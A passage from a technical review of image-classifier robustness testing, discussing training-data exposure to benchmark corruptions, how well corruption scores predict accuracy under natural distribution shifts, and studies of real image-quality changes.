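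They give three kinds of evidence. First, when they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar images. Second, models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off at a high value, while their scores on LAION-C vary widely. Third, when they used a CLIP model to compare the overall statistics of the image collections, ImageNet-C was closer to LAION (a distance of about 40) than LAION-C was (about 70).

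The search shows that such images exist in the training data, but not how common they are or how much they affect the models. The other two findings fit the argument but don't prove it, because LAION-C could be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. The strongest support may be Mintun and colleagues' finding that a small share of similar images is enough, though they showed this with small networks on small images. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the corrupted images, which would be very expensive at this scale.

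LAION-C uses six distortions that are unlikely to appear in ordinary web images. Li and colleagues applied them at five levels to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories. To check that the images were still recognisable, they took a large CLIP model trained on LAION and trained it further on over 336,000 other images with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

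| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift, with horizontal lines on top | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace the image | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the image | 64.4 | 89.8 |
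| Stickers | Patches of other images cover the object | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness changes from cell to cell in a grid | 88.2 | 97.8 |

After the extra training, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The model had not become better at recognising objects in general, so the gain illustrates how much exposure alone can add to a corruption score. LAION-C will therefore be useful only as long as developers don't train on it.

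Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people on the benchmark. The best models matched or outperformed people overall, although the best person still did better on the strongest vertical lines. This is evidence against the view that modern models do well only on familiar corruptions. However, people and models often made mistakes on different images, and the researchers think the models probably used clues such as the background.

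### When familiarity is an advantage

A user may reasonably reply that exposure is a good thing. If an app receives JPEG photographs, it doesn't matter whether its classifier is accurate on them because it is generally robust or because it learned from millions of JPEGs. A developer who knows what compression to expect should train on it.

Training on the test corruptions is right when the classifier will receive images with the same corruptions, at the same strengths, in use. The rule against this is meant for research on robustness to unfamiliar inputs, and there is no reason to apply it to a product with known inputs. For such a product, the JPEG score should count in full even if the classifier was trained on JPEG-compressed images.

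The same score can mislead when someone uses it to predict performance on other kinds of image. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight kinds of image would have been excellent for a service that received only those eight, but nearly useless on the ninth. A new phone camera, a different noise-removal program or a change from JPEG to another format could cause a milder version of the same problem. A developer who expects such changes also needs results on corruptions that were not in the training data.

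### Results for recent models

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied six widely used foundation models: four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs, such as a simple classifier, can use.

The researchers measured how far corruption moved each image's embedding. They made several corrupted versions of the image and found the radius of the smallest ball that contained all the embeddings, including the original's:

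$$R(x)=\min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \big\|f(x_k)-c\big\|$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of version k of the image, and c is the centre of the ball. The radius can't exceed 1, and it is 0 if the embedding is the same for every version. For JPEG compression of ImageNet images, the radius averaged 0.084 for one large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size and design. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

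They also measured the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers built on two of the models. Food101 is a set of food photographs in 101 classes:

| Model | Test set | Clean images | JPEG, quality 30 to 70 | Gaussian noise, 0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 68.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Food101 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 86.6 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
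| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Food101 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 89.7 |

These losses are small, but the corruptions are also mild. Every JPEG setting is weaker than ImageNet-C's level 1, and the strongest noise falls between levels 1 and 2. Even so, noise raised CLIP's error rate on Food101 from 8.0% to 13.4%.

Stronger noise still causes serious damage. The three concept-based classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 all use a smaller version of CLIP. At the highest noise level, one classifier's accuracy fell from 70% to 5%, and the other two got only 8% and 9% of the ImageNet images right. Noise was the most harmful of the ten corruptions in the study. Any noise in CLIP's 400 million training images was not enough to protect these classifiers.

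The two studies also found different effects from mild noise. Going by the PSNR figures of Zhang and colleagues, their weakest noise had a typical pixel error of about 0.06, the middle of the range Liu and colleagues used. This noise lowered one classifier's accuracy by 16 points, while the larger CLIP model lost an average of 2.4 points. The size of the model, the added concept layer or the order of resizing and adding noise could explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that a classifier is robust to noise just because it is built on CLIP.

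For vision-language models, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that severe noise and compression often do little harm, while enlarging an image or slightly distorting its shape can lower scores by up to 34 points. This pattern is consistent with the models having seen many noisy and compressed images in training, but doesn't prove it. The paper also reports that models with more parameters are not necessarily more robust. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a different benchmark, with 14 corruptions, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related.

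CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of the strongest current models. But developers still build classifiers on both, and those classifiers inherit whatever exposure the foundation model had in training.

### Checking for exposure

The easiest check is to read the training code and list every change it makes to images, including changes used to train any foundation model the classifier is built on. Comparing samples of the altered images with the test images is safer than relying on the names of the operations, which can be misleading. Rusak and colleagues point out that AugMix leaves out several operations that overlap with ImageNet-C but keeps posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels and can look much like heavy JPEG compression.

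If the training images are available, the tester can inspect a random sample. For JPEG, the quantisation tables show how strongly each file was last compressed. However, a clean sample is only weak evidence that the training set has no corrupted images. If none of 3,000 random images contains strong noise, the true share is probably below 0.1%, but in a training set of 400 million images that could still be almost 400,000.

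The most informative check is to compare the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues did. The tester sets the corruption strengths so that a reference model exposed to neither kind does equally well on both. For example, the reference model might get 60% right on both JPEG images and images with several unusual distortions, while the model under test gets 78% and 64%. Its lead is then 18 points on JPEG but only 4 on the unusual distortions, and the 4-point lead is the better guide to how it would handle a new corruption. The other 14 points are probably due to exposure, but the model's design might also suit JPEG images particularly well, so it helps to test a close relative of the familiar corruption too, such as WebP for JPEG or salt-and-pepper noise for Gaussian noise.

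A tester who can retrain the model can also train it briefly on the corruption and test it again. A large improvement, like the 30 points on LAION-C, means the model had not already learned to handle the corruption well. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may already have been trained on plenty of similar corruption, it may be robust without such training, or the corruption may have destroyed the information the model needs.

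Users of closed commercial models can't inspect the training data or code, and often can't retrain the model. They can still compare the model's results on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions, but they should report its exposure to these corruptions in training as unknown rather than absent.

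## Does the score predict accuracy on new photographs and video?

Users mostly care about noise and JPEG artefacts as a guide to how a classifier will do on new images, taken by other people in other places. The best evidence comes from studies that tested many classifiers on both corrupted images and natural shifts. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs very well, and a corruption score adds little. Scores on JPEG compression and noise are more informative for neighbouring frames of a video.

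### How the largest study made the comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They describe 78 models with ordinary training, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 with far more training data than ImageNet provides, but these counts add up to only 194. They used 38 corruptions, but most appear twice, once from the published ImageNet-C files and once generated in memory, so only 20 are distinct.

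There were seven natural shifts. The last column of this table shows how much of the variation among ordinary models a straight line based on clean accuracy explains, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Natural test set | Contents | Accuracy used for the prediction | Fit (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by a close copy of ImageNet's procedure | ImageNet validation set | 1.00 |
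| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | The same classes in ImageNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 1,109 video frames in 30 broad classes | The same classes in ImageNet | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 2,530 frames from YouTube videos in 24 broad classes | The same classes in ImageNet | 0.83 |
| Both video sets, neighbouring frames | Up to 20 similar frames around each of those frames | The single frames | not given |
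| ImageNet-A | Photographs in 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong | The same classes in ImageNet | see below |

In the neighbouring-frames test, a model gets credit for a scene only if it labels every frame correctly. Comparing this score with the model's accuracy on single frames measures its consistency.

ImageNet-A behaves differently because of how its makers chose the images. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy is associated with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines for models below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy.

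To test whether robustness to corruption predicts robustness to a natural shift, the researchers calculated each model's effective robustness on both and measured the correlation between the two. They used the ordinary models only to fit the lines and left them out of the correlations. Without this adjustment for clean accuracy, almost any two tests would appear correlated, because a better classifier tends to do better on both.

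### The average corruption score

The correlation between the average score over all corruptions and the score on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so each measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24 squared). If the 116 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.06 to 0.40. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

There was also very little variation to predict. For almost every model that Taori and colleagues list, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 lies between −1.4 and +2.1 points. On the ImageNet-C corruptions it reached +14.2. These two pairs of models, each with nearly equal clean accuracy, show the difference:

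| Model | Clean accuracy | Average on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, and a correction for image size | 79.8% | 43.4% | −1.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to training | 85.4% | 71.9% | +0.5 |
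| ResNeXt-101 with a billion Instagram images in training | 85.4% | 65.5% | +1.3 |

In the first pair, the model that led by 22 points on corrupted images also led by about 1.6 points on ImageNetV2. In the second pair, the model that did better on corrupted images did slightly worse on the new photographs.

The answer depends on the kind of natural shift. Taori and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The overall correlation with corruption robustness was again low, at 0.35, but it was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, whose effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about zero, gained 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Renditions change texture and colour far more than a new set of ordinary photographs does, so a network that relies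 less on fine texture could plausibly benefit. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) also reports a closer match between synthetic and real blur.

### JPEG and noise separately

An average over 20 corruptions could hide one that predicts well. Taori and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each corruption. The rows for single corruptions below use the published ImageNet-C files:

| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, single frames | YouTube, single frames | ImageNet-Vid, neighbouring frames | YouTube, neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
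|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial changes | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |

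For JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, the correlations with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are close to zero. With neighbouring video frames from ImageNet-Vid, the correlation is 0.80 for JPEG compression and 0.71 for Gaussian noise.

The likely reason is that the neighbouring-frames test resembles a corruption test. Both check whether a model's prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly but the scene does not. ImageNetV2 contains entirely new scenes, with different objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, so a model whose predictions are very stable under small changes can still misclassify its photographs.

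The high correlations may also come largely from adversarially trained networks, whose effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on those from YouTube. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes spread over many pixels, which should help with JPEG artefacts and noise too. Taori and colleagues note that it makes networks worse on coarse changes such as reduced contrast, much as Yin and colleagues found for training on noise. That would explain the negative correlations for fog. If these networks account for most of the pattern, a JPEG score would be much less useful for comparing two models that both had ordinary training. Calculating the correlation separately within each group of models would show whether this is the case.

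Despite the correlation of 0.80, the model with the highest effective robustness to JPEG is not necessarily the best choice for video. On neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version. Their accuracy fell less between single frames and neighbouring frames than their single-frame accuracy would suggest, but they were much less accurate on single frames.

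Small differences between the correlations aren't meaningful. When Taori and colleagues generated the corruptions in memory instead of using the published files, the correlation between brightness and ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The two versions differ only in their code and in the light JPEG compression of the published files, which shouldn't affect a real link between brightness and ObjectNet. The results for JPEG and noise were more stable. With the corruptions generated in memory, the correlations for JPEG and noise were 0.04 and −0.01 with ImageNetV2, and 0.80 and 0.68 with neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid.

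### Training on JPEG or noise

A correlation between two kinds of robustness does not show that improving one will improve the other. Both might depend on something else, such as the amount of training data. Changing only the training is a more direct test. Taori and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 for 120 passes through ImageNet, and for most of them applied one corruption at a random severity to each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent and robustness in percentage points:

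| Corruption in training | Clean accuracy | Average on corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness, YouTube single frames | Relative robustness, YouTube single frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 | | |
| JPEG | 73.6 | 41.8 | −0.21 | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | +0.21 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | +0.05 | +4.8 | +5.0 |
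| Pixelation | 68.5 | 39.6 | +1.17 | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Conversion to grey | 63.3 | 28.3 | +0.49 | +6.9 | +1.8 |

Training on JPEG raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by 0.15 points, and training on noise raised it by 0.57. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy figure has a standard error of about half a point, and either gain could be due to chance. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points with JPEG training and 3.2 with noise training. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls by roughly a point or more for each point of clean accuracy lost, so both networks were probably two or three points worse on the new photographs than the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues lost almost no clean accuracy when they trained on noise, so this loss is avoidable, but avoiding it would not by itself improve accuracy on new photographs.

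Taori and colleagues found no consistent gains on the other natural shifts, but on the YouTube frames, training on JPEG raised accuracy by 6.3 points and training on noise raised it by 4.0. With 2,530 images, sampling error is about one point, so these gains are probably real. Training on pixelated or grey images also helped, so the gains may not be due to the heavy compression of online video. Taori and colleagues do not explain the exception. The line for the YouTube frames also fits less well than the others, which makes the effective robustness figures less certain but does not affect the changes in accuracy.

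Brightness is the clearest example of why the correlations aren't enough. It had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 of any corruption, at 0.56, but training a ResNet-50 on changes in brightness raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.36 to −0.28. A brightness score might still be a weak clue to how existing models compare on new photographs, but it would become useless if a developer trained on brightness to improve it.

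The same problem arises with video. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between consistency across video frames and accuracy under changes in brightness, hue and saturation. The larger study by Taori and colleagues, which adjusted for clean accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5. Taori and colleagues also tested a network trained with saturation changes. It lost only 1 point of accuracy when they altered the saturation of test images, while an ordinary network lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

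### A more balanced set of corruptions

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a way to measure how far two corruptions test the same thing, which can help in choosing corruptions for a benchmark. Two corruptions overlap if making a network robust to one also makes it more robust to the other. Gaussian and speckle noise probably overlap, given Rusak and colleagues' results.

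*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) applies this idea to all 780 pairs of 40 corruptions and uses the overlaps to sort the corruptions into six categories. It then compares 21 models' scores on different sets of corruptions with the accuracy the models lose on natural shifts. The correlation was higher when a set covered more categories and represented them evenly.

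This makes sense if a natural shift is a mixture of changes, since an average over many similar corruptions mostly measures the response to one kind of change. Nine of the 20 distinct corruptions in Taori and colleagues' average are types of noise or blur. A more balanced average might have predicted natural shifts better, and Taori and colleagues say their result for the average does not rule this out.

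The two studies still seem to disagree about how useful synthetic corruptions are. The main reason is probably that Taori and colleagues remove the effect of clean accuracy, while the later study uses the plain accuracy drop. This invented example shows how much that can matter. The natural shift halves every model's odds of a right answer and the corruption divides them by five, so all three models have zero effective robustness on both:

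| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs | Drop | Accuracy on corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53.8% | 16.2 | 31.8% | 38.2 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 44.4% | 35.6 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 64.3% | 25.7 |

The correlation between the two drops is 0.99, even though no model is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. The corruption test therefore tells us nothing about accuracy on new photographs beyond what the clean scores already show, but someone who saw only the drops could conclude that the test was an excellent predictor.

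*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* describes its models' clean accuracies as comparable, which would limit this problem to an extent that depends on the models. In Taori and colleagues' results, versions of ResNet-50 that differ mainly in how they distort training images mostly have clean accuracies between about 74% and 79%. Adversarially trained versions go as low as 44.3%, and a version with extra training data reaches 81.2%. Even a narrow range matters on a test like ImageNetV2. If the shift halves the odds of a correct classification, a model with 74.6% clean accuracy drops by 15.1 points and one with 78.6% drops by 13.9. This 1.2-point difference is as large as many of the differences in effective robustness that the corruption score is supposed to predict.

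The sets of models also differ. With 21 models, a few unusual ones can strongly affect the correlation, and a measured value of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.82. Taori and colleagues' correlation for ImageNet-R more than doubled when they left out two groups of models. Anyone who uses such a correlation to select corruptions should therefore check the result on models not used in the selection.

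The two findings are compatible. A balanced set of corruptions can predict accuracy under natural shifts better than an unbalanced one, while clean accuracy still predicts it better than either. The most useful test of the balanced approach would be to repeat it on a large set of models, using effective robustness as the measure.

### When clean accuracy predicts the result and when it doesn't

The straight lines in Taori and colleagues' study are not peculiar to ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy before and after a range of shifts. They converted each accuracy to a probit, the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with that probability. It serves the same purpose as a logit. The table shows how much of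 the variation a straight line explained:

| Original data | Shifted data | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set of similar photographs | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
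| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models without pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Accuracy on clean images predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise worse than it predicts accuracy under most other corruptions. The reason for this also helps explain why a classifier's noise score is such a poor predictor of its accuracy on new photographs.

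Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple model. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with labels +1 and −1. The features of each example follow a normal distribution whose average is μ for one class and −μ for the other, with covariance Σ in both. (The covariance records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.) A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights w and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its clean accuracy satisfies

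$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})=\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

where the left side is the probit of the accuracy. The top of the fraction is the average sum for the +1 class, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the sum. Independent noise with standard deviation s leaves the average alone and adds to the variance:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{noisy}})=\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w+s^2\,\|w\|^2}}$$

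The extra term depends on the size of the weights, which clean accuracy does not determine, so two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean data but have very different accuracy on noisy data. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the data covariance, kΣ, the variance of the sum is multiplied by 1 + k for every classifier. Every probit is then divided by √(1 + k), and the points lie exactly on a line.

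A small example with two classifiers, each using one feature, makes the difference clear. One feature is a strong, coarse pattern and the other is a faint texture:

| | Coarse pattern | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the two classes | +2 and −2 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 2 | 0.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy with noise of 0.2 on both features | 84.0% | 67.3% |
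| Accuracy with noise of twice each feature's own standard deviation | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Miller and colleagues tested the idea on real images by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. With this noise, which is much coarser than ordinary Gaussian noise, the fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the mismatch between white noise and the structure of photographs causes much of the scatter. However, real networks are not linear, and the researchers could not explain why every corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

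A noise test measures how much a classifier depends on faint detail, which clean accuracy does not measure. This is useful if the classifier will receive noisy images. But clean accuracy already explains 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 among the 219 models compared, so a noise score can explain very little more.

Clean accuracy is also a poor predictor of accuracy under some natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumour tissue on slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging were different. Among models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals' slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strongly distorting the training images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. A suitable corruption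 score might help to choose among such models, but the study did not test this. It is safer to label some slides from the new hospital and test the models on them.

The study also makes effective robustness easier to measure on private data. One difficulty was having to train many ordinary models to fit the line. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that copies of a network saved after each pass through the training data fell on the same line as the finished models, as did models trained on only 1% to 80% of the data. They found the same pattern on several other shifts, including fog and satellite images. A tester could therefore get most of the points for a line from one or two training runs. This would not work for a shift like Gaussian noise, where the finished models don't follow a line.

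### Models trained on web data

Most of the models in these correlations were trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Models trained on web data could behave differently, because that data may include images like those in the new test set and the corruptions themselves, as Li and colleagues argue in *LAION-C*.

Only training on more data improved effective robustness on several of Taori and colleagues' natural shifts, and the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained with 300 million extra images dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted by the line. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so harder images alone don't explain even this smaller drop. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2. On ImageNet-R, extra data brought gains of up to 29.1 points, but the web images may have included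 paintings and sculptures, so these gains may reflect exposure to similar images during training, a problem that also affects tests with corruptions.

The correlation can also depend on how developers adapt a pretrained model. Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. The networks became more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. When the researchers used ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without further training, the results formed a different line, with a smaller drop for the same clean accuracy. Two CLIP models, also used without further training, were slightly above the ordinary line. On the wildlife cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line even after further training. A correlation measured on one kind of model may therefore not hold for another, or even for the same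 model after further training.

The 2020 correlations give reason to doubt that a high noise or JPEG score means a current web-trained classifier will do better on new photographs, but they were not measured on that classifier. A tester can measure its accuracy directly by labelling a sample of new photographs. With 1,000 photographs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is enough to catch a serious failure like the one on the hospital slides. Measuring the accuracy to within one point, the scale of most of the differences on ImageNetV2, would take about 6,000 photographs.

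## Does the score predict accuracy when real image quality changes?

A cheaper camera, a dim room or a messaging service mainly changes image quality, which is all a corruption test changes. The test should therefore predict accuracy better in these cases than it did on the new photographs in Taori and colleagues' study. Those photographs contained different objects and scenes, which noise and compression can't reproduce.

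In the ideal experiment, researchers would capture or transmit the same scenes at several real levels of quality, then apply a matching artificial corruption to the best copies. They would measure each classifier's accuracy on the good images, the really degraded ones and the artificially degraded ones. The corruption test ranks classifiers correctly if their order is the same on both degraded sets, and it correctly predicts the size of the loss if accuracy falls by the same amount on both.

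A test can rank classifiers correctly without predicting how much accuracy they will lose. Suppose classifiers A and B both get 80% of good-quality images right. Their accuracy falls to 75% and 70% on images taken in a dim room, and to 50% and 40% on images with added noise. The noise test correctly ranks A above B, but A loses 30 points in that test, six times the 5 points it loses in the dim room. Each study so far has carried out only part of the ideal experiment.

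### Blurred photographs and old cameras

The best result for corruption tests concerns blur. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, researchers collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They tested ten networks on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of artificial blur. The table gives error rates in per cent for seven of the ten:

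| Network | Clean images | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

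The networks ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur. Without the adversarially trained network, which was far worse than the others on all three sets, the correlation between error rates on the two kinds of blur is 0.94. The correlation between clean error and error on real blur is only 0.25, so the corruption test provided information that clean accuracy did not.

The gains were much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur. Across the nine networks, each one-point gain on artificial blur was associated with a gain of about a third of a point on real blur.

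JPEG scores also tracked error on real blurred photographs well. Across the same nine networks, error on these photographs had a correlation of 0.90 with corruption error for JPEG compression and 0.60 with corruption error for Gaussian noise. The higher correlation for JPEG is plausible, since blur and compression both remove fine detail. But with only nine networks, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that JPEG is the better guide.

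Testing a model with one corruption generally reveals most about its weakness to similar corruptions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found that models' accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category, such as two kinds of blur, and 0.10 when they were not.

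The Flickr photographs have no sharp copies, so nobody can measure how much the blur itself reduced accuracy. The most blurred photographs are probably also missing, because someone who calls a photograph a "blurry dog" can presumably still see the dog.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* also includes a test of a real change of camera. The researchers trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View images of shopfronts, all taken in North America in 2019 with a newer camera system. They then tested the networks on about 10,000 images from an older system, with the region and year unchanged:

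| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, new camera | Error, old camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The old camera raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points, while testing on shopfronts in France roughly doubled it. DeepAugment greatly improves scores on ImageNet-C, but here it did worse than ordinary training on images from either camera, so ImageNet-C scores would have been a poor guide to choosing a training method.

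### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind photographers can't check their pictures, so the flaws in them are real and varied. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, tested 100 ImageNet models on 8,900 photographs that blind people had taken with their phones to learn what was in them. The flaw labels come from *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), for which crowd workers marked the flaws they saw in each image. Bafghi and Gurari counted a flaw if at least two of five workers had marked it. The table shows how many points lower accuracy was than on photographs without flaws, averaged over the models:

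| Flaw | Photographs | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Partly covered | 169 | 17.5 |

Bad framing, rotation and covered objects reduce accuracy more than blur does, and ImageNet-C tests none of those three. Bafghi and Gurari warn that some of the groups are small. If a model gets 45% of the 287 dark photographs right, the 95% margin of error is ±5.8 points, which is larger than the measured drop in accuracy.

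The flawed and unflawed groups also overlap, because a photograph counts as unflawed if two workers saw nothing wrong with it, even if two others marked a flaw. Given the group sizes, at least 1,995 of the 7,147 labelled photographs must be in both groups, so the measured losses are probably too small.

Many photographs also have several flaws at once. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) separates their effects statistically, using a yes-or-no variable for each flaw. The same method would work for any test images whose flaws are labelled.

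Compared with ImageNet, accuracy was 41.9 points lower on photographs with these flaws and 31.6 points lower on those without them. About three-quarters of the loss on the flawed photographs therefore came from other differences, such as the objects and their surroundings, and a corruption test could at best have predicted the remaining quarter.

Bafghi and Gurari also compared 90 of the models on ImageNet-C and on the photographs with real flaws. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-C went with higher accuracy on the photographs, but each extra point on ImageNet-C corresponded to only 0.56 points on the photographs. For blur alone, the figure was 0.42, not far from the third of a point in the Flickr study.

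Models with special methods for robustness were no more accurate on the flawed photographs than their ImageNet-C scores predicted, while models trained on more data were 4.6 points more accurate than predicted. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the robustness methods are too closely fitted to ImageNet-C's corruptions, which agrees with Mintun and colleagues' results on unfamiliar corruptions. But the 60 robustness models used very different methods, and an average could hide a few that work well.

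### The same pictures at different camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to the ideal experiment by photographing the same pictures many times. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and varied the camera's ISO setting, shutter speed and aperture, with two ceiling lamps on or off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Its test set uses 1,000 of the pictures, each photographed at 27 manual settings and five times on automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

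They then trained an existing ResNet-50 further in several ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 200 classes, using the manual settings for the new photographs:

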